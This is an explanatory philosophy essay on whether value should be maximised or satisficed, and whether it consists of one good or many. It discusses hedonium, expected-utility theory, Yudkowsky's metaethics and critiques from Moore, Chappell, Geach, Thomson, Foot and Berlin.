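# Joy in the Merely Good: Should Value Be Defined by the Maximum or by Many Ordinary Goods?

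## Two questions about value: what it consists of, and how much of it to seek

Value theory is the philosophical study of which things are good and how good they are. One of its disputes is whether a life, or the future of humanity, goes best when it holds as much as possible of some single thing or when it holds many ordinary goods, such as friendship, health, knowledge, play and beauty. The phrase "joy in the merely good" comes from the last line of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), a short essay on what the word "good" refers to. "Merely" there means that such goods have no further essence of goodness behind them, not that they are second best.

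Suppose humanity could choose between two futures. The first is what Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call common-sense utopia in *No Easy Eutopia*. At any time, a hundred billion people are alive, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

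The second future contains only the most intense pleasure possible, repeated as often as matter and energy allow. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses. Very efficient computers could run a copy of an animal's nervous system on much less energy than the animal needs, and designers could then strip the program down to the features that yield the most pleasure. If such hardware could feel anything, as the example assumes, then a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, would consider all human and animal life negligible beside a galaxy with a sizable share of its resources devoted to hedonium. Shulman works out the implications of hedonistic utilitarianism without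 arguing for it.

Someone may prefer common-sense utopia because of what she thinks value consists of, or because of how much of it she thinks we should seek. She may think that pleasure is only one good among several, so that a universe of bliss without friends or knowledge lacks most of what matters. Or she may accept that only pleasure is good, and still think that a hundred billion very happy people are enough. She can answer either question without having answered the other.

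### One good or many, the best or enough

Monists about value hold that only one kind of thing is good in itself, while pluralists hold that several kinds are. The standard example of monism is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Philosophers had argued over hedonism for many centuries before Jeremy Bentham, one of its adherents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes his claim that pain and pleasure alone show us what we ought to do. A hedonist can value friendship and learning as sources of pleasure, so a list of the things a person cares about does not show whether that person is a monist.

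The second question is how much value to seek. Maximising means choosing an option that no other available option is better than. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four positions.

| | Seek the best | Stop at enough |
|---|---|---|
| One good | A hedonist who would turn every reachable galaxy into hedonium | A hedonist who has a pleasant life and turns down a more pleasant one |
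| Many goods | A pluralist who looks for the best possible mixture of knowledge, beauty, friendship and pleasure | A pluralist who settles for common-sense utopia although a better future is available |

A pluralist can seek the most value possible, and a hedonist can be content with less. These positions are as coherent as the two that people tend to treat as the whole choice, the maximising hedonist and the contented pluralist. Elinor Mason points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) that utilitarians need not be monists, since they can aim at the greatest well-being and hold that well-being is itself a list of different things. Amartya Sen proposed that utilitarians record utility as a set of separate quantities, one for each kind, instead of a single amount. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* also counts "ideal utilitarianism" as a pluralist view, one that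 tells people to bring about the most good and recognises goods besides pleasure. A maximising pluralist may be as demanding as the maximising hedonist, and would give up common-sense utopia for a better mixture of goods.

The philosopher G. E. Moore can be called a monist or a pluralist, depending on how the terms are defined. He thought that many different things are good, and that they are all good because they have one simple property, goodness, in varying amounts. Mason therefore classes him as a monist at the foundation and a pluralist about the things that have value. If monism means that only one kind of thing is good in itself, Moore is a pluralist. Words like "well-being" are similarly ambiguous. "Well-being" seems to name one thing but may be shorthand for health, pleasure and a sense of achievement taken together, so "maximise well-being" could belong in either row of the table.

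A monist can stop at enough, because the claim that only pleasure is good doesn't imply anything about how much of it to seek. A hedonist can enjoy a good dinner without asking whether the restaurant next door would have been better. On some readings, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* notes, the ancient Epicureans took the complete absence of pain to be the limit of pleasure. If so, a person free of pain already has the best there is, and being content with it isn't satisficing. A satisficer believes that something better is available and does not take it, and whether that can be reasonable is disputed.

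Conduct also does not reliably show which position someone holds. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of right action from a decision procedure, which is how a person decides what to do. Someone who constantly tries to produce the most happiness may produce less of it than someone who attends to her friends and her work. A strict maximiser could therefore recommend living like a contented pluralist.

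### Value functions and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Much writing about the future describes value with a single number. Writers can do this without being monists, because a number for the whole outcome is compatible with any list of goods.

A value function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists call it a utility function when it describes a particular agent's preferences. The simplest kind records only the order of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. We can't tell from either set whether the traveller finds Bangkok nearly as attractive as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

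Measuring those distances requires gambles. We offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference. If that chance is 3/4, and we set the value of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the value of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The lottery's expected value is this sum of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

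The method takes for granted that people judge lotteries by their expected value. In 1944 John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, showed what would justify the assumption. They considered a person whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
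- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then putting B in place of A in a lottery, and leaving the rest of the lottery alone, never makes it worse.

According to the theorem, we can assign a number to each outcome so that such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. She can therefore be described as maximising the expected value of a function. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit such a numbering meets all four conditions.

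Each condition has its critics. Completeness requires everyone to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that everyone must be able to do so. Many people insist that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. That preference would violate continuity, but the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The second pair differs from the first only in that 66 chances in 100 of $2,400 have been removed from both options. Independence implies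 that this change should not affect which option a person prefers. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that the condition is too strict.

Accepting all four conditions commits a person to very little about what is good, because none of them mentions pleasure or any other good. The outcomes can be entire histories of the world, and the utility function can take account of friendship, truth, music, fairness and anything else the person cares about. It gives each outcome one number because it evaluates the outcome as a whole, and that number is not another good within the outcome. Yudkowsky similarly argues that minds with any utility function are possible, so the idea of a utility function is not enough to determine what to value.

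The theorem also leaves open how much value to seek. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, which is distinct from choosing it. On this view, a satisficer can rank her options consistently, recognise which is best, and choose the second best. She may be wrong to do so, but she does not violate the four conditions.

### How goods combine

A pluralist who uses a value function has to decide how to combine the goods in an outcome. Value is additive if each good counts regardless of the others, and multiplicative if losing one good removes the value of the rest. Suppose we score two futures from 0 to 1 on each of three goods.

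| | Happiness | Knowledge | Friendship | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| Future B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Future B is better if value is additive, but if value is multiplicative, future B is worthless and future A is better. The three goods and their scores are the same under both rules.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may behave more like the product. They give the examples of a population of happy, free people who are all clones of one another, and a highly diverse population of engineered, happy drones. They think each could fall far short of ideal despite doing well on most counts. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain, and whose overall well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

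In its strict form, the multiplicative rule is hard to believe of a single life, since few people would say that a happy, learned hermit has a life worth nothing. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, discusses a milder principle, that a life without pleasure cannot be good for the person who lives it, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. This makes the value of the other goods depend on pleasure, but the value of pleasure need not depend on them. Philosophers disagree about the principle, and some who reject hedonism accept it. Pummer puts more weight on a weaker principle, that enough pain in a life without pleasure limits how good that life can be. Hedonism directly implies this. A pluralist who says that the limit applies only once pain reaches a certain amount has to accept that a tiny amount of extra pain can make an enormous difference in well-being between two otherwise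 identical lives. Pummer finds that implausible and counts it against pluralism. Moore held, more loosely, that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, but he offered no formula.

The independence condition allows the values of goods to combine in ways other than addition, because it concerns the prizes of a lottery, only one of which comes about. When happiness and friendship occur in the same future, the theorem leaves open how they interact.

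The choice of rule matters a lot for hedonium. The scores in the table stop at 1, but suppose happiness has no upper limit and a universe of hedonium scores 1,000 for it and 0 for knowledge and friendship. The sum is 1,000, far more than future A could score. A pluralist who adds goods together and puts no ceiling on pleasure can therefore end up choosing the same future as the hedonist. Multiplying the scores prevents that result, because the product is 0. But if happiness scores 1,000,000 and the other two goods score 0.01 each, the product is 100. To protect any of the goods, a pluralist needs more than the belief that there are many of them, for instance the claim that each good has a ceiling, or that no amount of one makes up for too little of another.

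### Worth having, and close to the best possible

A utility function has no natural zero. The traveller's scale ran from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, with Bangkok at 0.75, but a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 describes her preferences equally well, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neither scale shows whether she is looking forward to her holiday or thinks all three cities are bad, because a utility function shows only how outcomes compare with one another.

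To say that a future is worth having, we need a zero point, and the natural choice is having no future at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to extinction, by which they mean that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor. They assign 1 to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways they might go. Any future above 0 is then worth having, but only a future near 1 is close to the best feasible. They call a future mostly great if its value is about 0.5 or higher.

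If common-sense utopia scores 0.1 on this scale, its people are still wonderfully happy, and it is still far better than extinction. But the score implies that a bet with an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, would be better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the view that implies it is not intuitively obvious. They still think that most futures, including many that would be wonderful in absolute terms, fall far short of the best.

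Much of the argument about ordinary good futures goes wrong at this point. One side says that such a future would lose most of the value it could have had, and the other replies that everyone in it would be free, safe and happy. Both statements can be true, so the reply doesn't refute the original claim. A society's score can even fall when nothing in the society has changed. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, and astronomers discover that humanity could reach twice as many galaxies as they had thought, the best feasible future becomes about twice as good. The score of a society on one planet then drops by about half, although nobody living there is worse off.

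The same distinction applies to the two futures in the original choice. A hedonist can agree that common-sense utopia is worth having and still consider it, in Moorhouse and MacAskill's words, "a tremendous waste of resources" that could have gone into machines for producing bliss. A pluralist who adds goods together can agree that a universe of bliss is worth having, since pleasure is one of the goods on her list, and still think that it lacks nearly all the others. Both would choose either future over extinction. A pluralist who multiplies goods would not prefer the universe of bliss to extinction, because on her view a future with only pleasure has the same value as no future.

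## Whether goodness is anything beyond particular goods

A hedonist and a pluralist who argue about hedonium disagree about which things are good. They may also disagree about what it is for anything to be good, which is a question in metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the field as an attempt to understand what moral thought and talk presuppose, including whether there are moral facts and how they relate to facts about psychology and happiness. Yudkowsky's August 2008 essay is about metaethics, and its main claim is that goodness is nothing apart from things like truth, happiness and sentient life.

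### The label and what it stands for

Yudkowsky begins by guessing that his readers value the lives of their friends and family, truth for its own sake, art, freedom, jokes and difficult games. When something happens, a person's brain assesses it by values like these and attaches a label to the result, and she recognises this label as "good". He thinks people mistake the label for a further property of the event.

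Less than two weeks earlier, he had explained in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) what the label does. Suppose a child is lying on a railway track, and flipping a switch will stop the train. If someone should flip the switch, then she should pull the string that flips it, and press the button that pulls the string. A simple planning machine could work this way, marking every situation in which the child lives and passing the mark back to whatever leads there, until it reaches an action the machine can take. People do something similar with far more goals. They also reason about rightness the way they reason about colour or poison. After noticing that several couples ought to look after their children, they conclude that parents in general ought to. This shortcut saves a lot of planning, but it makes rightness look like another feature of the things around us.

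Judgements about such a feature can still be true. Suppose someone's brain automatically registered the remainder when a number of objects is divided by five. Groups of 17 and 2 would look alike to her, since both leave a remainder of 2. She would be wrong to think the remainder is a physical attribute, like electric charge, but right that it is 2. Yudkowsky thinks that "saving the child was right" can be true in the same way, although physics has no term for rightness.

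He then explains why the label seems detachable from what it stands for. Neither one value nor five can settle whether a complicated event is good, because every rule we propose has a counterexample. Even saving the child would be wrong, in his view, if it left everyone on Earth unable to love. Goodness need not be anything beyond these particular values, even if the failure of one rule after another makes it seem so. In the same way, a team has no extra member besides its players, though no single player is the team.

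The argument depends most on the claim that once we have counted all the goods, nothing is left over. Yudkowsky defends it by asking how anyone could tell a label of "good" with no criterion behind it from an equally empty label of "bad". He also argues against his younger self, who believed that he knew nothing about morality. If that were true, he would have had no grounds for rejecting the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Rejecting it would have shown that he already had some standard.

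This makes it plausible that "good" must stand for something definite, but it doesn't prove that it stands for a list of goods. Yudkowsky's own account includes more than a list, because he counts the arguments that would change a person's mind, and the standards by which she would judge them, as part of what she means by "right". The account must also include some way of combining goods, since adding and multiplying them can rank the same two futures in opposite orders. He can still hold that no separate essence makes these things good.

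If Yudkowsky is right, "What makes happiness good?" either has a very quick answer or is malformed. Someone asking it may want to know why happiness meets a standard that already includes happiness, which is like asking why 4 equals 4. Or they may want a reason that would persuade a mind with no values at all, and he thinks no such reason could exist. Many other questions about goodness remain open. For example, whether someone should press the button depends on what the string is tied to, and whether a new law is good may take years of argument to settle.

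He tells anyone looking for a justification to "look to the living child, successfully dragged off the train tracks". The rescue is right because the child lives, and nobody could separate the rightness from the rescue and attach it to another act.

The title of the essay echoes *Joy in the Merely Real* (2017), a collection of Yudkowsky's earlier essays about science. Its epigraph comes from *Lamia*, in which John Keats complains that philosophy has moved the rainbow into "the dull catalogue of common things". Yudkowsky answers that a rainbow is no less beautiful once we understand it, and that people who can't enjoy real, explicable things will have nothing to enjoy. The later essay applies the same thought to morality. Someone who hoped for a separate essence of goodness and finds none still has her family, and mathematics is still elegant. In *The Meaning of Right* he adds a reason not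 to become a nihilist, which is that the nihilist treats the absence of a value tag on the world as if it were a tag marked zero.

None of this is an argument for satisficing. Yudkowsky took up metaethics because he wanted to build an artificial intelligence that would do what is right. Soon afterwards, he argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future not guided in detail by human values would be worth almost nothing.

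### Moore's open question

Moore had argued against this kind of view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", for instance, then asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be the same as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Nobody who understands the words can doubt that a pleasant thing is pleasant, but people do doubt that every pleasant thing is good. Moore concluded that goodness and pleasantness are different properties. He thought the same test would defeat any definition of goodness in terms of natural properties, roughly those that the sciences study. He held that goodness, like yellow, is simple and indefinable.

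He could apply the test to Yudkowsky's view. Suppose we write down everything Yudkowsky counts as good, with the weights and the arguments that might change them, and call the result F. "This future scores highly on F, but is it good?" still seems a sensible question, and adding more goods to F does not change that.

Moore and Yudkowsky largely agree about which things are good. Moore thought the greatest goods were affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty, and Yudkowsky would count both. Meanwhile, a hedonist can agree with Yudkowsky that goodness has no separate essence and add that it consists of pleasure alone. So denying that goodness has a separate essence does not by itself favour many goods over one. In his essay, Yudkowsky supports pluralism by observing that every simple rule has counterexamples, but a committed hedonist will dispute those counterexamples.

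Naturalists, who hold that goodness is a natural property, usually answer Moore with the example of water. For centuries people knew what "water" meant without knowing that water is H₂O, and when chemists first proposed this, a competent speaker could have doubted it even though it was true. Two expressions can therefore differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Other naturalists defend definitions of "good" directly, and point out that a correct definition may be too complicated to recognise, just as someone who hasn't done the multiplication can wonder whether 17 × 23 is 391.

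Yudkowsky replies that "right" and his description of the standard are two ways of referring to the same thing, which nobody can put fully into words. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he also predicts that the question would feel open even if someone wrote the standard out correctly. A person's sense of rightness is about life, truth, friendship and so on, not any function. Since she can't inspect the workings of her own brain, she wouldn't recognise the written version as the standard she had always used.

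If that prediction is correct, the question would feel open whether or not goodness is a natural property, so the feeling is no evidence for or against naturalism. The comparison with water also has a weak point. Chemists could discover what water is because people already agreed that they were asking about the stuff in rivers and rain, and a naturalist needs something comparable to settle what "good" refers to. Yudkowsky uses the speaker's own standard, as it would develop if she heard every argument, and this was the part of the theory that his commenters attacked.

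### Whether people who disagree talk past each other

A commenter signing as Richard, whom Yudkowsky identified the next day as the philosopher Richard Chappell, imagined Bob saying that abortion is wrong and Sally saying that it isn't. Richard argued that, on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's statement is true if abortion is contrary to Bob's norms, and Sally's is true if abortion is compatible with hers. Both could then be true, just as one person can truly say "I am tall" while another truly says "I am not tall". But Bob and Sally, he said, are contradicting each other. He concluded that, since moral disagreement exists, whatever Yudkowsky was analysing was not morality. Another commenter, Roko, complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person.

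Yudkowsky had already answered a related question in the comments, about how morality differs from personal preference. He distinguishes what causes a judgement from what justifies it. Suppose someone chooses walnut ice cream over almond because she prefers walnuts. If her tastes reversed, she should choose almond, so the justification for her choice depends on her state of mind. But if a pill made her want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. Its wrongness does not depend on her state of mind, even though her brain produces the judgement that it is wrong. Yudkowsky compares this to the way the answer a calculator displays for 2 + 3 depends on its transistors, although the sum is not about transistors.

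The distinction rebuts the charge that "good" just means "what I approve of". On that view the pill would make killing right, and Yudkowsky's theory correctly implies that it wouldn't. But the distinction does not answer Richard's objection. Bob and Sally can each apply the pill test to their own standard and find that its verdict on abortion doesn't change when they imagine wanting something else, yet they may still be using different standards. Chappell later suggested that Yudkowsky had moved the subjectivity from what "right" means to why it means that. On this reading, "right" means something like "promotes life, happiness and truth", which doesn't mention the speaker, but it has that meaning because the speaker cares about those things.

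Roko made a similar point. Yudkowsky had described his metaethics as "real and objective, just not universal", and observed that whether the child is off the tracks does not depend on anybody's feelings. Roko agreed about the child, but replied that if Yudkowsky had started with different beliefs, he would have used the word "good" for something else and been equally confident of its objectivity. Another commenter imagined telling a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips that "good" means "makes more paperclips", and argued that the rest of the essay would apply to it just as well. Yudkowsky answered in 2012 that such a machine makes no claims about goodness, any more than a pocket calculator does. In his view, saving lives really is better than making paperclips, because "better" expresses our standard. This is consistent, but it gives no reason for preferring our standard that doesn't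 already rely on it, which Yudkowsky accepts as unavoidable.

Yudkowsky's more direct reply to Richard is that Bob may be wrong about his own morality. *The Meaning of Right* describes a person's standard as too large to write down and unknown to the person who uses it. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel. Confusion about consciousness may have led him to generalise badly about what makes something a person. Or a religious upbringing that he now rejects may still be biasing his judgement without his noticing. When he and Sally argue, they are comparing rough estimates of what each would believe after learning all the facts and thinking for a million years. If they would end up agreeing, they already have something to be right or wrong about, so their dispute is genuine. Yudkowsky expects much of this agreement among human beings because their minds share much the same design.

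This reply accounts for many real disputes, but it makes the existence of moral disagreement depend on a psychological prediction that people's ideas of the good would converge. One commenter saw no reason to expect this. In a case Yudkowsky considers, three people find a pie and one of them, Zaire, insists on having all of it. Zaire may have made a mistake in reasoning from a shared idea of fairness, or he may be wrong about the facts. But if he means something different by "fair", then in Yudkowsky's view he and the others don't disagree about fairness and just want different things.

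Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept. In *Moral Kombat*, a paper on moral disagreement, Sonya and Kano seem to agree about every relevant empirical matter but still dispute a moral question, and most of us assume that if she is right, he is wrong. The standard examples are older. As Plunkett (2013) explains, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who calls gentle people "good" and cannibals who use the word for people who collect many scalps. Hare thought that they plainly disagree, so they must mean the same thing by "good", and he proposed that its meaning lies in the desire-like attitude it expresses. Baker traces a second example, Moral Twin Earth, to Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons in 1991. In it, the inhabitants of two planets apply their moral words by different standards, for example the greatest happiness on one and a set of strict duties on the other. If each planet's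 standard settled what its words referred to, travellers from the two planets could not contradict each other, but it seems to most readers that they could.

Yudkowsky could deny that real disagreement requires shared meaning. People can be in conflict without contradicting each other. Zaire and his companions can't all have what they want, and they may also be fighting over how everyone should use the word "fair", since whoever wins that fight gets more pie. This explains why the quarrel doesn't feel like a misunderstanding, but not the thought that one side is mistaken, which is what matters to Chappell. He holds that two people who know all the facts, and would never change their minds, can still disagree about what there is reason to do.

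Chappell's position also has a drawback. He needs a standard independent of two fully informed people to say that one of them is mistaken, and he accepts that the facts about what is reasonable are basic and cannot be analysed further. Such facts resemble Moore's indefinable goodness, and anyone who doubts that they exist can conclude instead that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, inferred this from people's disagreements. Chappell thinks naturalists would do better to say that all moral claims are untrue than to redefine them. He compares Yudkowsky's theory to claiming that the tooth fairy exists because one's mother put the coin under the pillow.

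So the objection partly succeeds. Yudkowsky can explain how people argue about morality, how they make mistakes, and why wanting something doesn't make it right. But he can't explain how two people whose standards would never converge could have a moral disagreement in which one of them is wrong. Anyone who is certain that such disagreements occur has a reason to reject his theory, though not to stop valuing friendship or knowledge.

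### Caring about honesty, and caring about whatever is good

If the living child justifies the rescue, the child also seems to be what the rescuer should care about. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods, including health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure, and says these are what motivate people who try to do what is right.

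Michael Smith based an argument on a similar observation in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He distinguished two ways of caring about the good. A person may care directly about honesty, justice, or how her children and friends are doing, which philosophers call *de re* concern. Or she may care about doing whatever is good, under that description, and care about honesty only because she believes it is good, which they call *de dicto* concern.

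Smith wanted to explain why good people's motives follow their moral judgements. Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for the other party. Smith thought that the judgement itself produces the new motive in anyone who is practically rational. His opponents, called externalists, hold that a moral judgement moves only those who have some separate desire to act on it. Smith argued that they would have to explain the woman's change of motive by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Her concern for justice and for her children would then derive from that desire. Smith called such a motive a fetish. He compared it to an example of Bernard Williams's, in which a man can save only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams said that the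 man has "one thought too many" if he saves her because morality permits a husband to do so in such circumstances.

Most readers agree about the husband, but an externalist needn't claim that good people have only the general concern. A mother can love her children directly and also want to do what is right. Her love is enough on most days, but the general concern matters when she is exhausted, or when what her son wants would be unfair to someone else's child. Similarly, the voter may care about justice for its own sake and also want to correct herself if she has misunderstood what justice requires. Smith's example shows that it would be bad for the general concern to replace the others, but it could still be good to have.

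People who may be mistaken about value have a particular need for the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. One of Yudkowsky's examples of moral progress is that people came to see the lives of slaves as having value. A slaveholder might care sincerely about honesty, his family and his friends, and not at all about his slaves. None of the things he cares about directly gives him a reason to ask whether he should care about anything else. If he also wants to do what is right, he has a motive to listen when somebody tells him that he is wrong.

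In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson applied Smith's charge to people who hedge between moral theories, for example by giving up meat in case animals matter more than they think. In his view, a good person responds to the features that make an act wrong, such as an animal's pain, and need not also worry about wrongness itself. On this view, the slaveholder should notice his slaves' suffering and care about it, without needing any interest in "the good". That would be better, but it describes a man who already has the right answer, and the difficulty concerns someone who doesn't. As Ron Aboodi argues in *One Thought Too Few* (2017), a person can be reasonably unsure what matters in itself when a great deal depends on finding out. She may know everything biologists can tell her about pain in fish and still not know how much weight to give it. She can't rely on a direct concern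 for fish to motivate her inquiry, because she is still trying to decide whether to have that concern.

Yudkowsky's theory has room for both motives. He counts the arguments a person has not yet heard as part of what she means by "good", so wanting to do whatever is good amounts to wanting to act on the values she would have after hearing them. This desire has content, and it would lead her to read, argue and listen to people who disagree with her. It would also give her a reason not to treat her present list of goods as final. Moore could recommend the same conduct on different grounds, because someone who believes in a separate property of goodness can also be wrong about which things have it.

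## Whether values can be summed into one quantity to maximise

Someone willing to revise her list of goods can still want the future to contain as much good as possible. This aim assumes that one future can be better than another, and not only better for someone or better at something. It also assumes that goods as different as friendship and knowledge can be compared, and that the right response to a good thing is to bring about more of it. Philosophers have challenged all three assumptions, and their objections would still apply if humanity could rearrange the universe without using any effort or resources.

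### Whether a future can be simply better

Moore thought that goodness, like yellow, is a property that things simply have. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" does not work like a colour word. A red car is a car and is red, and two people could establish these facts separately. One might see that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with better eyesight sees that it is a car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is a car" with "it is good". "Good" is more like "big". A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal. Geach called such adjectives attributive, and he thought that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. When someone calls a thing good, we need a noun, such as "car" or "knife", to know what they are claiming.

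This does not make the word "good" ambiguous. Geach compared it with "the square of". We square 2 by multiplying it by 2, and 3 by multiplying it by 3, so no single multiplier squares every number, but each number has only one square. Similarly, a good knife and a good stomach have different qualities, but anyone who knows what knives are for can find out whether a particular knife is good.

Some nouns are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. Geach thought "event" was one of them, so he considered it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. We can still say that being murdered was bad for Caesar as a living creature, that it was a good end for someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god, or that his killers' act was good or bad. Someone who wants history as a whole to go as well as possible seems to be asking the same sort of question as whether the murder was a good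 event, but about a very long event.

In *Goodness and Advice*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) uses this line of thought against consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever would make the world best. She first explains why the view is so attractive. Alfred presses a doorbell, a circuit closes, a bell rings, and someone inside is pleased. None of this would have happened if he had danced a jig instead. Since acting just is making the world go differently, it is natural to think that whether Alfred ought to press the doorbell depends on whether the world would go better if he pressed it than if he did something else.

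To apply this idea, we have to know which events are good. Bentham's answer was pleasure, but some people take pleasure in the pain of others, and Thomson does not think this pleasure is a good event. It is unclear what other answer to give. If my team beats yours in the final, I say "That's good" and you say "That's bad", and it is hard to see how anyone could show that one of us is right. We also can't add up who gains and who loses, because that would imply that I ought to impose a small loss on you whenever I would gain more from it than you would lose.

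Thomson concludes that we cannot find the answer because we have not asked a real question. In her view, all goodness is goodness in some way. A thing can be good for making cheesecake, good for Alfred, good at chess, good to taste or morally good, but it can't be plain good. St Francis was good and so is chocolate. If both had the same property, we could ask which had more of it, but it makes no sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Her objection applies to a pluralist who wants the best mixture of goods as much as to a hedonist, because both need some outcomes to be better than others.

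The examples show that "good" often needs completing, but they don't show that it always does. Someone can think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while admitting it is an excellent missile. The question about St Francis and chocolate sounds absurd because it compares a man's character with a taste. The absurdity goes away if we ask whether the world would have lost more without St Francis or without one bar of chocolate. Geach himself says in a footnote that we should expect a good Creator to make a good world. He seems to accept "world" as a noun that can go with "good", so we only need to say what makes a world good.

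We also seem to understand that a world with less agony is better. Thomson can reply that it is better for the people who would otherwise have been in agony. But suppose we have to choose between two policies, and our choice affects who will be born over the next thousand years. One policy leads to billions of lives of agony, and the other to billions of happy lives. The happy people would never have existed under the first policy, so it is hard to name anyone for whom the second future is better, yet nearly everyone would say that it is better. The choice between common-sense utopia and a universe of hedonium also involves different beings in each future.

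Philippa Foot offered an explanation of why we understand such claims. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), she traced the appeal of utilitarianism to the thought that it can never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. She denied that "better state of affairs" has a clear sense of the kind this thought requires, rather than looking for exceptions to it. The phrase has a sense within benevolence, because benevolent people want others to do well. If a fire is going to kill either one person or five, they hope it kills one, and they would obviously hope for the future without agony.

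Foot thought that other virtues, such as justice, limit what benevolence may aim at. Suppose doctors could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. A utilitarian says that five survivors are a better outcome than one, and asks what could justify choosing the worse outcome. Foot held that a just person has already ruled out the killing, and that there is no standpoint outside the virtues from which its result is the best state of affairs. A just person therefore does not have to explain why she prefers something worse.

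If Foot is right, a scale that runs from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1 can still measure what a benevolent person would hope for, but not whether she may do whatever it takes to get there. A maximiser might try to include justice in the scale by deducting a large amount for every killing. If the deduction is large enough, this gives the answer Foot wants about the visitor. But if killing one person would prevent five other murders, the deduction applies once if she kills and five times if she doesn't, so killing scores higher, though many people think it would still be wrong.

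A maximiser has an easier way to satisfy Geach and Thomson. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) agrees with them that nobody can be simply better than anybody else, only better in some respect. The claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means at chess, at spelling or in creativity. But Chang allows the respect to be just a list. "Goodness as a career" might stand for salary, interesting work, pleasant colleagues and time for one's family, taken together. A maximiser can similarly use "goodness as a future" to stand for happiness, knowledge, friendship and fairness. That specifies the respect in which one future is better than another, but the maximiser still needs a way to weigh the items on the list.

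### Conflicts between goods

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that however carefully people weighed goods, they could not produce a perfect society. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988, he describes three beliefs he had found in Plato, the major religions and the Enlightenment. They are that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. If these beliefs are right, we can at least imagine a perfect life, even if nobody ever lives it.

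Berlin lost his faith in the third belief when he read Machiavelli. Machiavelli wanted proud, brave and resourceful citizens who could restore something like the Roman Republic. He saw that people who lived by Christian humility would not create such a state, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two ways of living. Berlin found further conflicts within modern societies. Liberty conflicts with equality, because "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Strict justice conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity conflicts with careful planning. Berlin argued that anyone who says these conflicts will disappear in a perfect world is no longer using the words with our meanings. He therefore thought that a world in which all good things coexist was incoherent as well as out of reach.

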